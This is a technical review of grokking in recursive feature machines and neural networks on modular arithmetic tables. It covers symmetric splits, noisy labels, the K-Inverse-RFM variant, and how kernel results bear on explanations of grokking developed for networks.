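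A fall in entropy isn't sufficient for grokking either. In a fully connected network trained on addition modulo 41, entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, but test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. Khanh and colleagues suggest that such networks fail because they lack the attention mechanism that helps transformers learn waves. However, the networks of Mallinar and colleagues also lack attention and still grok, so the cause must be more specific.

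Khanh and colleagues did not test their measure on an RFM, but propose the entropy of the AGOP as future work. Their threshold could hardly carry over to the feature matrix M. If M has the block form that Mallinar and colleagues report, each non-constant wave contributes two eigenvalues, c₁ + |μ| and c₁ − |μ|, where μ is the factor by which C multiplies that wave. These sum to 2c₁ whatever the stripes are. For p = 61, the eigenvalue total outside the constant direction is therefore spread evenly over 60 pairs, and the entropy can't fall below log 60 / log 122 ≈ 0.85 unless the constant direction takes a large share of the whole. That share would have to be about 45% for the entropy to reach the threshold of 0.609. The entropy might still dip measurably before the jump, but nobody has published a curve that would show this.

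### Other forecasts

Several other groups have proposed early signals of grokking in networks. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) builds on earlier results about how sharply the loss curves in directions perpendicular to the path of training. This curvature started to grow 600 to 1,600 steps before generalization. Across 43 runs, this lead time was proportional to the time of grokking raised to the power 1.27. Because the lead time depends on the time being predicted, a forecaster would have to take the constants from earlier runs and solve for the time of grokking.

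According to *ILDR* (2026), the weight norm usually changes at or after the transition, and spectral measures generally give little lead time. The paper instead proposes a signal based on how cleanly the network's internal representations separate the classes.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) probably sets the strictest standard. It criticizes one set of spectral early-warning indicators because the researchers behind them reported no lead time, calibration, false-alarm rate or comparison with simpler predictors. Its own spectral indicator, which used no labels, looked promising initially but failed a confirmation test. Neither circulant deviation nor AGOP alignment has been tested this way.

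Many of the signals proposed for networks have no direct equivalent in an RFM, which has no training loss to oscillate and no weights moving down a loss surface. The obvious candidates for predicting the transition are quantities computed from M alone, such as its change from one round to the next. A convincing measure would have to distinguish runs that will generalize from runs on symmetric splits that never do.

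## Training sets on which the kernel fails, 2025 and 2026

The successful runs so far used a random sample of correctly labelled cells. Two later works changed the sample, and the recursive feature machine (RFM) then failed on cells that it normally gets right. Tomàs and colleagues (AISTATS 2026) left out cells in patterns that match a symmetry of addition. Pasternak, in a 2025 master's thesis released online in July 2026, added wrong labels, drew cells unevenly and changed how the inputs encode numbers.

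### Relabellings that keep the sum

The sum a + b modulo p doesn't change if a goes up by k and b goes down by k, or if the two operands trade places. Combining the two gives 2p relabellings of the table, with k running from 0 to p − 1:

- shifts: (a, b) → (a + k, b − k);
- swaps: (a, b) → (b − k, a + k).

Modulo 5 with k = 1, the shift takes (2, 2) to (3, 1), and the swap takes (3, 1) to (1, 3). All three cells hold 4.

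Tomàs and colleagues call these 2p maps the symmetry group of modular addition and offer a proof that no others exist. But far more rearrangements of the table keep every sum. For example, (a, b) → (2a, b − a) is not on the list, and modulo 5 it takes (1, 3) to (2, 2), which also sums to 4. Any shuffle of the cells that hold the same answer keeps every sum, which gives 216 rearrangements for p = 3, against 6 on the list. The proof wrongly concludes that two cells with the same answer must be the same cell.

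Among maps that rename each operand separately, with or without a swap, only the 2p maps preserve the sum. If π(a) + σ(b) = a + b for all a and b, then π(a) − a = b − σ(b). The left side doesn't depend on b and the right side doesn't depend on a, so both equal a constant k. The experiments require only this narrower result, because an RFM that starts from the identity is unaffected by how the operands are named but can be affected by other rearrangements.

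Each swap leaves the p cells with b = a + k in place and pairs the rest as mirror twins. For k = 0, the cells left in place are the pairs (a, a) on the main diagonal, and the twin of any other cell (a, b) is (b, a). Every cell stays in place under exactly one swap and has a twin under each of the others.

A symmetric split is a division into training and test cells that one of these relabellings leaves unchanged. Shifts give only trivial examples when p is prime, because repeating a shift takes a cell to every other cell with the same answer. All the cells with a given answer would then be on the same side of the split, and the model would have to predict answers it had never seen. Under a swap, the training set can contain every answer. A random half of the table is practically never symmetric, because modulo 61 each of the 1,830 pairs of cells that a swap exchanges would have to land on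 the same side by chance.

### Leaving out a diagonal

Tomàs and colleagues trained a recursive feature machine (RFM) on the whole table except one cell, and it got that cell wrong. When they held out two cells, it got them right only if no single swap left both cells in place.

They then held out all 61 pairs (a, a) modulo 61 and trained on the other 3,660 cells. Test accuracy was 0% with both kernels. Returning some of the diagonal cells to the training set did not improve accuracy on the rest, but removing other cells from the training set did. This table gives the test accuracy after they moved randomly chosen cells from the training set to the test set. For multiplication, they started by holding out the cells that a different swap leaves in place.

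| Task and kernel | Cells moved | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, Gaussian | 0 | 0% |
| | 1 | 98% |
| Addition, quadratic | 0 | 0% |
| | 100 | 62% |
| | 200 | 91% |
| Multiplication, Gaussian | 0 | 0% |
| | 10 | 13% |
| | 20 | 98% |
| Multiplication, quadratic | 0 | 0% |
| | 100 | 65% |
| | 200 | 97% |

The test set in the second row has 62 cells, so 98% means the machine misses about one. The machine learned the task when trained on 3,659 cells but not when trained on 3,660.

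When Tomàs and colleagues moved cells from the training set to the test set in mirror pairs, (a, b) together with (b, a), accuracy stayed near zero however many pairs they moved. The number of training cells therefore does not matter here. Moving only one cell of a pair makes the split asymmetric.

They found the same failures modulo 32 when they held out the cells that stay in place under one, two, four or eight different swaps. They also report results for other commutative groups, but the two they plot are equivalent to addition modulo 55 and addition modulo 21. The first combines addition modulo 5 with addition modulo 11.

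### What symmetry implies for the features

Part of this behaviour follows from the equivariance of the RFM. Renaming the operands only permutes the rows and columns of M, and renaming the answers leaves M unchanged. If some renaming maps the training set to itself, the runs before and after the renaming are identical, so M must equal its permuted version in every round.

The complete addition table has many renamings of this kind. For any i and j, replace a by a + i, b by b + j and the answer c by c + i + j. Every cell is still correct. The entry of M that links first operand a to second operand b must therefore equal the entry that links a + i to b + j. Since i and j can be anything, all entries of the off-diagonal blocks are equal:

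$$M = \begin{pmatrix} c_1 I + c_2\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top & c_3\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top \\ c_3\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top & c_1 I + c_2\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top \end{pmatrix}.$$

The form of the diagonal blocks follows in the same way, by also multiplying a, b and c by a non-zero number.

An RFM that starts from the identity and trains on the complete table therefore never develops stripes, however many rounds it runs. Its off-diagonal blocks are constant, a case that Mallinar and colleagues exclude as degenerate. When stripes do appear, they must come from the uneven choice of training cells. The earlier count of matching neighbours in the first average gradient outer product (AGOP) suggested this, and the result here is exact for every round and both kernels.

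### A proof that the held-out diagonal fails

With the main diagonal held out, fewer renamings leave the training set unchanged. Adding i to the first operand and j to the second now does so only if i = j, but multiplying everything by a non-zero number u still does. If p is prime, these renamings together can map any pair of different numbers to any other such pair. Each off-diagonal block of M therefore has one value on its main diagonal and another value everywhere else.

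Such a block is exactly circulant, so its circulant deviation is zero even in a run with zero accuracy, as the plots of Tomàs and colleagues had suggested.

With this M, the similarity of two pairs depends only on which numbers they share, in the same position or in opposite ones. Take the held-out pair (2, 2) modulo 5. Eight training pairs contain a 2:

| Training pairs | Answer |
|---|---|
| (2, 0), (0, 2) | 2 |
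| (2, 1), (1, 2) | 3 |
| (2, 3), (3, 2) | 0 |
| (2, 4), (4, 2) | 1 |

None of them contains 4, the correct answer. The other training pairs are all equally similar to (2, 2), so they don't help identify it either.

Solving the regression turns this into scores. All numbers play the same role in the similarity matrix K, and the score of answer c for the pair (a, a) works out as

$$f_c(a,a) = u + \frac{k_1-k_0}{\lambda}\,N_a(c).$$

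Here N_a(c) counts the training pairs that contain a and have the answer c. It is 0 for the correct answer and 2 for every wrong one. u is the same for all answers, k₁ and k₀ are the similarities of (a, a) to training pairs with and without an a, and λ is a positive eigenvalue of K. Because M has no negative eigenvalues, k₁ is larger than k₀ for both kernels when p is at least 5, except in the degenerate case where they are equal and all answers tie. The correct answer therefore scores lowest, and all the wrong answers tie. In the first round with the quadratic kernel modulo 61, the scores are −0.016 for the correct answer and 0.017 for each of the 60 wrong ones.

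The form of M is the same in every round, so further rounds can't help. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and a regression with a unique solution. Renaming the second operand extends the proof to the diagonal of any other swap. The proof does not cover multiplication, which is equivalent to addition modulo p − 1, because p − 1 is not prime.

### What remains unproved

The argument proves much less about the other symmetric splits. If the training set consists of randomly chosen pairs (a, b) together with their reversals (b, a), the only renaming that leaves it unchanged is the swap itself. The off-diagonal blocks of M are therefore symmetric matrices, and the machine gives (a, b) and (b, a) the same scores. Since a + b = b + a, this symmetry does not prevent the machine from generalizing. The machine failed in every such experiment by Tomàs and colleagues, but no one has proved why.

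With a single held-out cell, symmetry forces all 60 wrong answers to have equal scores, so the correct answer must rank first, rank last or tie with the rest. In the experiments it does not rank first. The exact solution for the first fit ranks it last, but there is no proof for later rounds.

Two held-out cells with the same answer would be an informative case. Some swap always exchanges them, so the split is symmetric, but no swap leaves both in place. Tomàs and colleagues' rule for two held-out cells predicts success here, but they report no result for this case.

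It is also unclear how much asymmetry is enough. Removing one training cell was enough for the Gaussian kernel on addition, but the quadratic kernel still got 9% of its test cells wrong with 200 removed. Tomàs and colleagues leave open whether the kernel or its bandwidth causes the difference. If the loop can amplify an imbalance of one cell in 3,660, it might also amplify rounding errors and, given enough rounds, escape from a symmetric split on its own. They saw no sign of this in their 60-round runs on symmetric splits.

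### Starting from another feature matrix

The equivariance argument also requires a starting matrix that the renaming leaves unchanged, such as the identity. Tomàs and colleagues tested a starting matrix that encodes one particular swap. They trained an RFM with the main diagonal modulo 29 held out, then used its final AGOP in place of the identity to start a new RFM with the Gaussian kernel on a random half of the table.

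The new machine fitted its training cells but learned only that a + b = b + a. It got a test cell right exactly when the cell's mirror twin was in the training set. The result was the same for all 29 swaps, for both addition and subtraction. When the training set is a random half of the cells, an off-diagonal test cell's twin has about an even chance of being in it, so test accuracy should be about 48%.

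A different starting matrix can also raise test accuracy on a symmetric split. Tomàs and colleagues held out the pairs (a, a + 10) modulo 29 and trained on all the others. Test accuracy was 100% when they started from the matrix that encodes the plain swap of a and b, and 0% when they started from the identity. But the machine had not learned to add. For each held-out pair (a, a + 10), the training set contained (a + 10, a), which has the same answer, and the starting matrix makes the two look alike. When they removed some of these swapped pairs from the training set, the machine got the matching test cells wrong, and when they removed all of them, it got every test cell wrong.

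These experiments narrow the paper's main finding, that generalization requires breaking a symmetry in the training set. The machine misses about half of its test cells in the first experiment, although the random half it trains on has no symmetry. In the second, it gets all the held-out cells right despite a symmetry in the training set. Tomàs and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry of the training set does not fully explain the outcome and that different kernels or models may behave differently on the same split. The starting matrix matters as much as the data, and their finding applies to runs that start from the identity matrix.

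### Networks on a mirror-symmetric split

Networks seem to do better on this kind of training set. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) compares two splits for addition modulo 61, with ten networks on each. The first split used a random 33% of the table for training, and about 800 of the 2,494 held-out pairs had their mirror twin in the training set. The second used 55%, and no held-out pair had its twin in the training set. The second split is unchanged by the plain swap, like the ones on which the RFM fails. The paper plots the point where held-out accuracy rises for both splits, which suggests that the networks generalized on the second split too, where they had no twins to copy from.

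A likely reason is that a network starts from random weights, which are not symmetric even when the data are, so training has an asymmetry to build on from the first step. An RFM that starts from the identity can get an asymmetry only from the training set. Starting the RFM from a slightly randomized identity would test this explanation, but Tomàs and colleagues did not try it.

### Wrong labels

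Pasternak found a second kind of failure. He trained RFMs and networks on half of each table modulo 61, after corrupting 2% to 32% of the training labels in steps of two percentage points. The tables covered the four arithmetic operations and the greatest common divisor.

The networks' test accuracy stayed above 80%, while the RFMs' accuracy dropped quickly. At 32% corrupted labels, the gap was 68 percentage points.

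In every round, an RFM fits its training labels almost exactly, including the wrong ones, and computes its next features from that fit. The number of matching neighbours roughly indicates how much wrong labels damage those features. With correct labels and half of the table in training, an entry that links the two operands gets about 7.6 matches in the first AGOP, all from cells on one wrapped diagonal. If a random 32% of the labels are wrong, only about 3.5 of these matches remain. Cells elsewhere in the table add about 4 accidental matches, where two neighbours with different sums have the same label. The stripes grow from small differences between diagonals, and the noise roughly halves this useful signal and adds scatter unrelated to addition.

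### Features or fit

A kernel machine that reproduces wrong labels could also fail in its final step, where those labels may distort its predictions even if its features are good. Pasternak ran two tests to tell these explanations apart.

In the first experiment, he used the activations of a network's first hidden layer as inputs to a Laplace kernel machine. With activations from a network trained at 16% noise, the kernel machine was close to perfect at all noise levels and did better than the network. Activations from a network trained at 32% noise gave lower accuracy, but still much higher than an RFM's.

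In the second test, he gave a kernel machine random circulant features, which had already made ordinary kernels generalize on clean data. This machine also did significantly better than the RFM on noisy labels. Both tests suggest that the RFM fails at learning features. The random circulant features are clearer evidence because a hidden layer's activations are a nonlinear function of the inputs, which no matrix M could reproduce.

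The networks' own features also remain useful after their accuracy falls. At 32% noise, a network's accuracy declined late in training as it overfitted, while a Laplace kernel on its first-layer activations kept improving. With ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, the kernel was up to 30 points more accurate than the full network at some stages.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found something similar under heavier noise. They trained networks with one hidden layer on half of the addition table modulo 113. For each neuron, they identified the strongest frequency in its outgoing weights and removed all other frequencies from its incoming and outgoing weights. The filtered network reached almost perfect test accuracy even when 80% of the training labels were wrong. The removed parts had mostly served to memorize the wrong labels. The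 networks had therefore learned the rule, but fitting the wrong labels hid it in their outputs. Like many measures of progress, the filter requires knowing that the solution consists of waves.

A network can also avoid fitting the wrong labels. In *To grok or not to grok* (2023), small networks trained with weight decay or dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) often generalized without memorizing any of the corrupted examples, so their test accuracy was higher than their training accuracy. An RFM without a substantial ridge penalty fits the wrong labels too, because the regression in each round fits every label.

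### Repeated and missing cells

In his second set of experiments, Pasternak drew training cells with replacement, so that some occurred several times and others never. Some schemes gave extra weight to cells whose operands are both divisible by 3, or to cells whose answer is divisible by 3. The RFM got much worse under every scheme, including the one that weighted all cells equally. The networks' accuracy stayed steady, except when he left out a third of the answers.

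When Pasternak deleted the duplicate cells, the RFM's final accuracy barely changed. Accuracy grew almost linearly with the number of distinct cells in the training set. Drawing as many cells as the table has, with replacement, misses about 37% of them. Half of the remaining cells make up about 32% of the table, not far above the 25% at which Mallinar and colleagues saw their RFMs' accuracy collapse modulo 97. So the RFM seems to need more distinct cells than a network, and the imbalance matters mainly because it leaves fewer of them.

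He also tried seven systematic exclusions from the training data:

- pairs with equal operands;
- pairs with different operands;
- odd numbers;
- even numbers;
- pairs whose second operand is greater than the first;
- numbers below 10;
- numbers above 50.

The network easily beat the RFM on six of the seven training sets for multiplication. The network did poorly only on the set that excluded pairs of different operands, which left at most the 61 pairs (a, a).

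The first exclusion removes the same cells as the main experiment of Tomàs and colleagues, but the resulting split may not be symmetric. If Pasternak trained on a random half of the remaining cells, as in most of his other experiments, the training set would contain many cells without their mirror twins.

Results are harder to interpret when the training set excludes every example containing a particular number. If a number never occurs as an operand in training, a one-hot encoding gives no information about it, and a model that treats numbers as arbitrary symbols can only guess how it behaves. In an RFM, the corresponding rows and columns of M become zero after the first round. Any advantage the network has in these cases must come from test cells whose operands appeared in training.

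### Remainders in place of one-hot lists

Pasternak's last change was to encode each number as its remainders after division by three numbers that share no factors. With 3, 5 and 7, for example, 38 becomes (2, 3, 3). Each remainder takes seven coordinates, so a pair of operands needs 42 instead of 122.

The kernel machines and the networks both did poorly, and the networks were often only slightly ahead. Both reached their best accuracy in the first or second round of training. Addition became easier and multiplication harder with the larger triples, (5, 7, 11) and (7, 11, 13).

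Addition may be difficult partly because the remainders lose information. The remainders of a + b follow from those of a and b, but remainders after division by 3, 5 and 7 repeat every 105 numbers, and the ordinary sum of two numbers below 61 can reach 120. Sums of 0 and 105, for instance, have the same remainders, but 105 is 44 modulo 61. A method that uses only these remainders therefore cannot get every cell right. The larger triples do not have this problem.

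The feature-learning explanation is incomplete here. A Laplace kernel on the network's first-layer activations still did worse than the network on multiplication, so later layers must also have contributed.

### K-Inverse-RFM

To close these gaps, Pasternak modified the RFM, building on unpublished work by Mallinar and Belkin. An ordinary RFM solves α = K⁻¹y. His version, K-Inverse-RFM, transforms the labels first:

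$$y_p = K^{d}\,y, \qquad \alpha = (K+\lambda I)^{-1}\,y_p, \qquad d=-1.$$

He also averaged the new M over several recent rounds, giving more weight to rounds with lower training loss, and raised the ridge penalty λ from 0.00001 to 0.01. He made both changes because the method tended to be unstable without them.

With d = −1, the machine reproduces the weights that an ordinary fit would have given each training cell, apart from the effect of the small ridge, rather than the training labels. For the ordinary quadratic kernel on the complete table modulo 61, the eigenvalues of K are 2 for patterns that depend on both operands jointly, 63 for patterns in single rows or columns, and 124 for the overall average. An ordinary fit divides each part of the labels by its eigenvalue, which favours the joint patterns over the row and column patterns by a factor of about 30. K-Inverse divides twice, which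 raises the factor to about 1,000. This should help the AGOP capture the modular sum, because all the information about it is in the joint patterns.

Pasternak offers another explanation, that the method lets the answers share features. The formula does not support this, because K⁻¹ multiplies each answer's labels separately. The answers share information only through M, as in any RFM.

On addition and multiplication with noisy labels, K-Inverse-RFM closed an average of 64% of the gap between the RFM and the network. It improved on the RFM by up to 39.3 points and performed about as well as the networks until roughly 14% noise. Its largest gain, 53 points, came when training cells were drawn with replacement and equal weights. It beat the RFM on all the exclusions. With remainder encodings, it used d = 0.4 or 0.6 (the thesis gives both values) and beat both the RFM and the network in five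 of six comparisons, though all three models were weak.

These figures are probably somewhat too favourable. In the K-Inverse comparisons, Pasternak reports the highest test accuracy that each model reached during training, not the accuracy at the end or at a point chosen with separate validation data. This favours models whose accuracy fluctuates or peaks early, and he made two of his three changes because of instability. He also does not show how much each change contributes. A larger ridge alone can make a kernel machine less sensitive to wrong labels, so an ordinary RFM with λ = 0.01 would have been a useful comparison.

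## What the kernel result says about neural networks and gradient descent

Recursive feature machines (RFMs) grok modular arithmetic without layers of weights or gradient descent. Most explanations of grokking depend on one or the other because researchers developed them for neural networks. The kernel result counts more heavily against an explanation meant to cover every case of grokking than against one meant only for networks.

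### What one counterexample can show

The RFM shows that neither neural networks nor gradient descent is necessary for a delayed jump, as long as its jump counts as grokking and its training loop really avoids gradient descent. In 2023, linear models and Gaussian processes had already shown delays without neural networks, but they used gradient descent.

The existing explanations may still be right for networks. For example, networks might grok because their weights shrink, even if RFMs grok for some other reason. Refuting an explanation for networks requires finding a network that groks without the supposed cause.

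Mallinar and colleagues conclude that a general explanation of grokking cannot depend on mechanisms specific to neural networks, and that explanations based on the size of the weights, efficient circuits or particular optimizers cannot account for their kernel results. Both conclusions are correct if these explanations are taken as originally stated, but grokking may have no single general explanation. Because of the RFM result, *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* does not claim that grokking requires a particular architecture. It conjectures that networks and RFMs share only the discovery of features relevant to the task.

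### Weights that start too large

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attributed the delay to the size of a network's weights. They trained networks at many fixed weight norms, rescaling the weights after every step, and recorded the training and test loss at each norm. The training loss curve is L-shaped, high at small norms and close to zero above some critical norm. The test loss curve is U-shaped, with its lowest point near the critical norm.

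A network that starts far above the critical norm w_c soon finds nearby weights that fit the training data. The gradient of the training loss then almost vanishes, and only weight decay still moves the weights. With decay strength γ, the norm falls as w₀ exp(−γt) from its starting value w₀, and it reaches the critical norm at

$$t \approx \frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\gamma}.$$

If the starting norm is twice the critical one, this takes 23 units of time at γ = 0.03 and 0.7 at γ = 1. Liu and colleagues tested the formula on a small network trained on 100 examples to imitate another network. When they doubled the usual starting weights, the time to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to γ, while the time to reach 95% training accuracy did not depend on γ. The 2026 proof for ridge regression relies on the same slow decay.

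They also produced delays on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules by enlarging the starting weights, though for the digits they also had to cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000. These delays were generally less dramatic than on arithmetic, where ordinary starting weights are enough to produce a delay. They argue that the difference arises because a network with a random representation of the numbers has to classify on the order of p² cases, while one with a good representation has to classify on the order of p. The critical norm therefore falls as the representation improves, and a starting norm that suited the poor representation becomes too large for the good one. Keeping the norm small throughout training almost eliminated grokking on arithmetic.

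An RFM has no weight decay and no oversized starting weights, so this mechanism, in the form Liu and colleagues describe, cannot cause its delay. There is stronger evidence that the mechanism does not fully explain grokking in networks. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023), a two-layer network trained on modular arithmetic without weight decay grokked while its weight norm increased. A falling norm is therefore not necessary for grokking even in networks, but it can still be a cause, since changing the starting norm or the weight decay lengthens or removes the delay in many networks.

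### Efficient and inefficient circuits

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) also relies on weight decay, but compares two mechanisms, or circuits, inside the same network. One memorizes the training examples and the other computes the answer by a rule. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, keeps falling as the score for the right answer grows, even after the network gets every training example right, while weight decay penalizes the larger weights that produce those scores. Training therefore eventually favours the circuit that produces larger scores for the same weight norm, which the paper calls the more efficient one.

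Grokking then needs a generalizing circuit that is more efficient than the memorizing one but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one right everywhere and the other right only on the training set, each multiplied by a learned weight. The test loss fell late when the first table was more efficient and slower to learn. It never fell when the first table was less efficient, and it fell without delay when the two were equally quick to learn.

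The theory also predicts how the size of the training set affects grokking. The memorizing circuit must store each additional example, while the generalizing circuit handles new examples without storing anything more. Memorizing should therefore be more efficient below some critical number of examples. If a network that has already grokked continues training on a set well below that size, its test accuracy should fall, and the drop should not depend on the strength of weight decay. With a training set near the critical size, test accuracy should rise late but only part of the way. Varma and colleagues predicted both effects, "ungrokking" and "semi-grokking", before observing them. In one case of semi-grokking, test accuracy stopped rising at 83%.

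These results support the theory, and the RFM does not weaken them as evidence about networks. The RFM fits by squared error without weight decay, so the balance between larger scores and smaller weights does not arise in the same form.

An RFM could, however, be used to test whether ungrokking is specific to that balance. The loop would run to 100% test accuracy on half of the addition table, then continue from the learned M on only 15% of the table, below the roughly 25% that RFMs needed modulo 97. The first refit might still do well, because M already has its stripes. If accuracy then dropped in later rounds, ungrokking would not require weight decay and would be weaker evidence for circuit efficiency.

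### From lazy to rich training

A network can fit its training data while its features hardly change. Suppose its output is multiplied by a factor α of 100. The unscaled output then has to change by only 0.01 for the final output to change by 1, so the weights barely move. In this "lazy" regime, the network behaves like a kernel machine with the fixed kernel

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot\nabla_w f(w_0,x'),$$

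where w₀ contains the starting weights and the gradients are with respect to the weights, unlike those in the AGOP. This is called the neural tangent kernel. In the "rich" regime, the weights move far enough to change the features.

Kumar and colleagues propose that a network groks when it first fits the data lazily, with a kernel poorly suited to the task, and learns better features later. The training set must be large enough for the network to generalize with those features but too small for it to generalize with the starting kernel. In their main example, the label is the square of a weighted sum of D inputs. The starting kernel needs about D²/(2ε) examples, where ε controls how much weight it gives to quadratic functions. With D = 100 and ε = 0.5, that is 10,000 examples, while a network that learns features can succeed with on the order of 100. Generalization can be delayed at training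 set sizes between these two numbers.

Kumar and colleagues tested this by changing α. A larger α lengthened the delay and a small one removed it. In the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues, adjusting α alone made grokking gradually disappear. Kumar and colleagues also argue that large starting weights matter because they make training lazier. Rescaling the outputs or the labels has the same effect on training and on grokking.

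An RFM superficially follows the same course, since its first kernel is fixed in advance, cannot generalize on this task, and is then replaced by learned kernels. Mallinar and colleagues reject the comparison because the RFM's features improve throughout the period when test accuracy stays flat, so there is no phase without feature learning. They make the same objection to the 2023 account by Lyu and colleagues, which also has an early and a late phase. Mallinar and colleagues' evidence from networks is more mixed, because on addition and subtraction circulant deviation improved only after a delay.

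The disagreement is mostly about whether early feature learning is absent or just slow. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) examined this in networks by separating the last layer, the "readout", from everything before it, the "encoder". They studied addition modulo 113, the composition of permutations of five objects, and the parity of three signs out of 40. For one measure, they projected the encoder's activations onto random subspaces and found the smallest dimension at which a linear classifier could still separate the classes at least half the time. A smaller dimension means a cleaner representation.

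Chou and colleagues found that the representation improves gradually before the jump in test accuracy. Meanwhile, the readout adapts to the training examples faster than the encoder finds features that generalize. An RFM matches this description closely, with M as the representation and the weights α as a readout that fits the training cells perfectly in every round.

The kernel result thus contradicts the claim that grokking always requires a strict lazy phase, but it supports the broader idea that grokking occurs when a model fits the data faster than it learns features. Kumar and colleagues attribute grokking to "delayed feature learning", which could mean either. A slowed-down RFM would help test the broader idea. Each round would move M only a small part of the way toward the new matrix instead of replacing it, much as a larger α slows feature learning in a network. If the delay before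 generalization grew in proportion to the slowdown, RFMs and networks would share a cause of grokking that does not depend on the details of either model.

Tomàs and colleagues suggest that a network's change from lazy to rich training may correspond to an RFM's change from a kernel that treats all renamings of the numbers alike to one that suits the task. They leave a more formal comparison to future work.

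### Loss spikes and rounding errors

Thilak and colleagues proposed in 2022 that grokking comes from "slingshots", spikes in the loss caused by optimizers that adapt their step sizes, such as Adam. Kumar and colleagues countered by producing grokking with plain gradient descent, which does not adapt its step sizes. A small network that Mallinar and colleagues trained with plain stochastic gradient descent and weight decay also grokked. The RFM adds little to this evidence, although it has no optimizer and its training loss stays at zero. Spikes may still help trigger grokking in the runs where they occur.

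Prieto and colleagues drew attention in 2025 to numerical errors in the softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. With two possible answers, if the right one's score is x higher than the other's, its probability is 1/(1 + exp(−x)). In 32-bit arithmetic, the denominator rounds to exactly 1 once x exceeds about 16.6. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and so is the part of the gradient that would raise the right answer's score, so training can lose part of the gradient that would otherwise keep changing the network's weights.

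Rounding in the softmax can matter only for models that use one. RFMs do not, and neither do the quadratic networks that Mallinar and colleagues trained with squared error. Both grok, so this rounding is not necessary for grokking, but it could still affect whether and when a network trained with cross-entropy generalizes.

### Refits and training steps

The RFM's jump meets the definition of grokking used here even though the model fits its training data perfectly in the first round, because that definition does not require a gradual fit.

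A refit also does much more fitting than a single training step. For the quadratic kernel modulo 61, the eigenvalues of the first similarity matrix K lie between 2 and 124, so simple gradient descent on the fitted function would need up to about 215 steps to reduce the training error a thousandfold, which the exact solve does at once.

A more serious difference is what keeps the model changing. After a network has fitted its training data, the loss is small, and something such as weight decay or the remaining loss has to keep moving the weights. Identifying it is a large part of explaining grokking in networks. An RFM keeps changing by design, because every round computes a new M even if the last fit was perfect. The kernel result therefore cannot show why networks continue to learn after they have memorized their data.

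But neither the refitting nor the exact training fit explains by itself why test accuracy jumped after a delay when the training set was a random half of the table. The loop could have improved test accuracy steadily from the first update, or settled on features that never generalize, as it does on the symmetric training sets.

### Is the loop a hidden optimizer?

The claim about gradient descent faces a different objection, that the AGOP update may be doing the work of a gradient step. Huang, Labarrière and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Index Models with Hyper-Kernel Ridge Regression*, studied kernel machines whose feature matrix is learned by minimizing an explicit objective. In the notation used here, it is

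$$\min_M \min_f \;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 + \lambda\,\|f\|_M^2,$$

where ‖f‖²_M = αᵀKα measures the size of the predictor. One of their two algorithms solves exactly for f, takes a gradient step on the features and repeats. Huang and colleagues note that an RFM is close to this algorithm, with the AGOP update in place of the gradient step. Their paper concerns labels that depend on a few directions of the input, not modular arithmetic, and the resemblance alone does not show that the AGOP update lowers the objective.

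The link can be made more exact for the modular experiments. As λ goes to zero, the machine fits every label, so the first term of the objective vanishes. The features then matter only through the size of the predictor, which for p answers is

$$N(M) = \sum_{c=1}^{p} y_c^\top K^{-1} y_c,$$

where y_c contains the training labels for answer c. A smaller N(M) means that the features allow a smaller function to fit the same labels. For kernels of the form k(xᵀMx′), such as the quadratic kernel, the derivative is

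$$\frac{\partial N}{\partial M} = -S, \qquad S = \sum_{i,j} k'(x_i^\top M x_j)\,(\alpha_i\cdot\alpha_j)\,x_i x_j^\top.$$

The update that Boix-Adsera and colleagues derived from their theorem about trained networks can be written as M_{t+1} = (M_t S M_t)^{1/2}, with the same matrix S. At an invertible fixed point, M² = MSM, so S must be the identity. This is exactly the condition for the derivative of N(M) + tr(M) to be zero. With M = WᵀW, tr(M) is the weight decay penalty. The update can therefore have an invertible fixed point only where gradient descent on a norm-penalized objective would also stop.

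In arithmetic modulo 61, the usual AGOP update weights pairs of training inputs in nearly the same proportions, so an ordinary RFM should converge near the same kind of point. The comparison by Boix-Adsera and colleagues does not cover the Gaussian kernel, which depends on distances instead of inner products.

The two-cell example modulo 3 gives a small check of whether AGOP updates lower N after accounting for the scale of M. For the quadratic kernel, doubling M divides N by four, so the product N(M)·tr(M)² does not depend on that scale. If we count only the three input coordinates in use, one AGOP update lowers the product from 4.8 to 2.05. Most of the drop comes from removing a direction that neither training pair uses, since that change alone would lower the product to 2.13. The same calculation for a full run modulo 61 would be much more informative.

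The loop stops where an objective is stationary, but some rounds may not lower that objective. If every round reliably did, the loop would settle. But on some data, such as the parity of a few signs, the loop with the theorem's update becomes unstable if it continues after it has converged, and Boix-Adsera and colleagues have to stop it early.

An earlier argument for the connection is weaker. *For HyperBFs AGOP is a greedy approximation to gradient descent* (Gan and Poggio, 2024) considers hyper basis function networks, a 1990 design that combines a distance-based kernel with a learned matrix W. Its proof uses a simpler model, h(Wx), with a single training example and W = 0 at the start. Each gradient step then adds a multiple of xᵀ to each row of W, so WᵀW and the gradient outer product are both proportional to xxᵀ, the only direction possible with one example. The proof also does not carry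 over to the hyper basis function network itself. The gradient in the paper's appendix contains W as a factor, so it is zero at W = 0 and gradient descent would never leave that starting point.

Gan and Poggio also compared the two ways of learning features on images. On photographs of objects (the CIFAR-10 dataset), their AGOP version reached 45.8% accuracy and gradient descent reached 46.6%. On handwritten digits, they reached 96.9% and 97.3%. The two methods could still learn in quite different ways despite their similar accuracy on these tasks, and Gan and Poggio did not test modular arithmetic.

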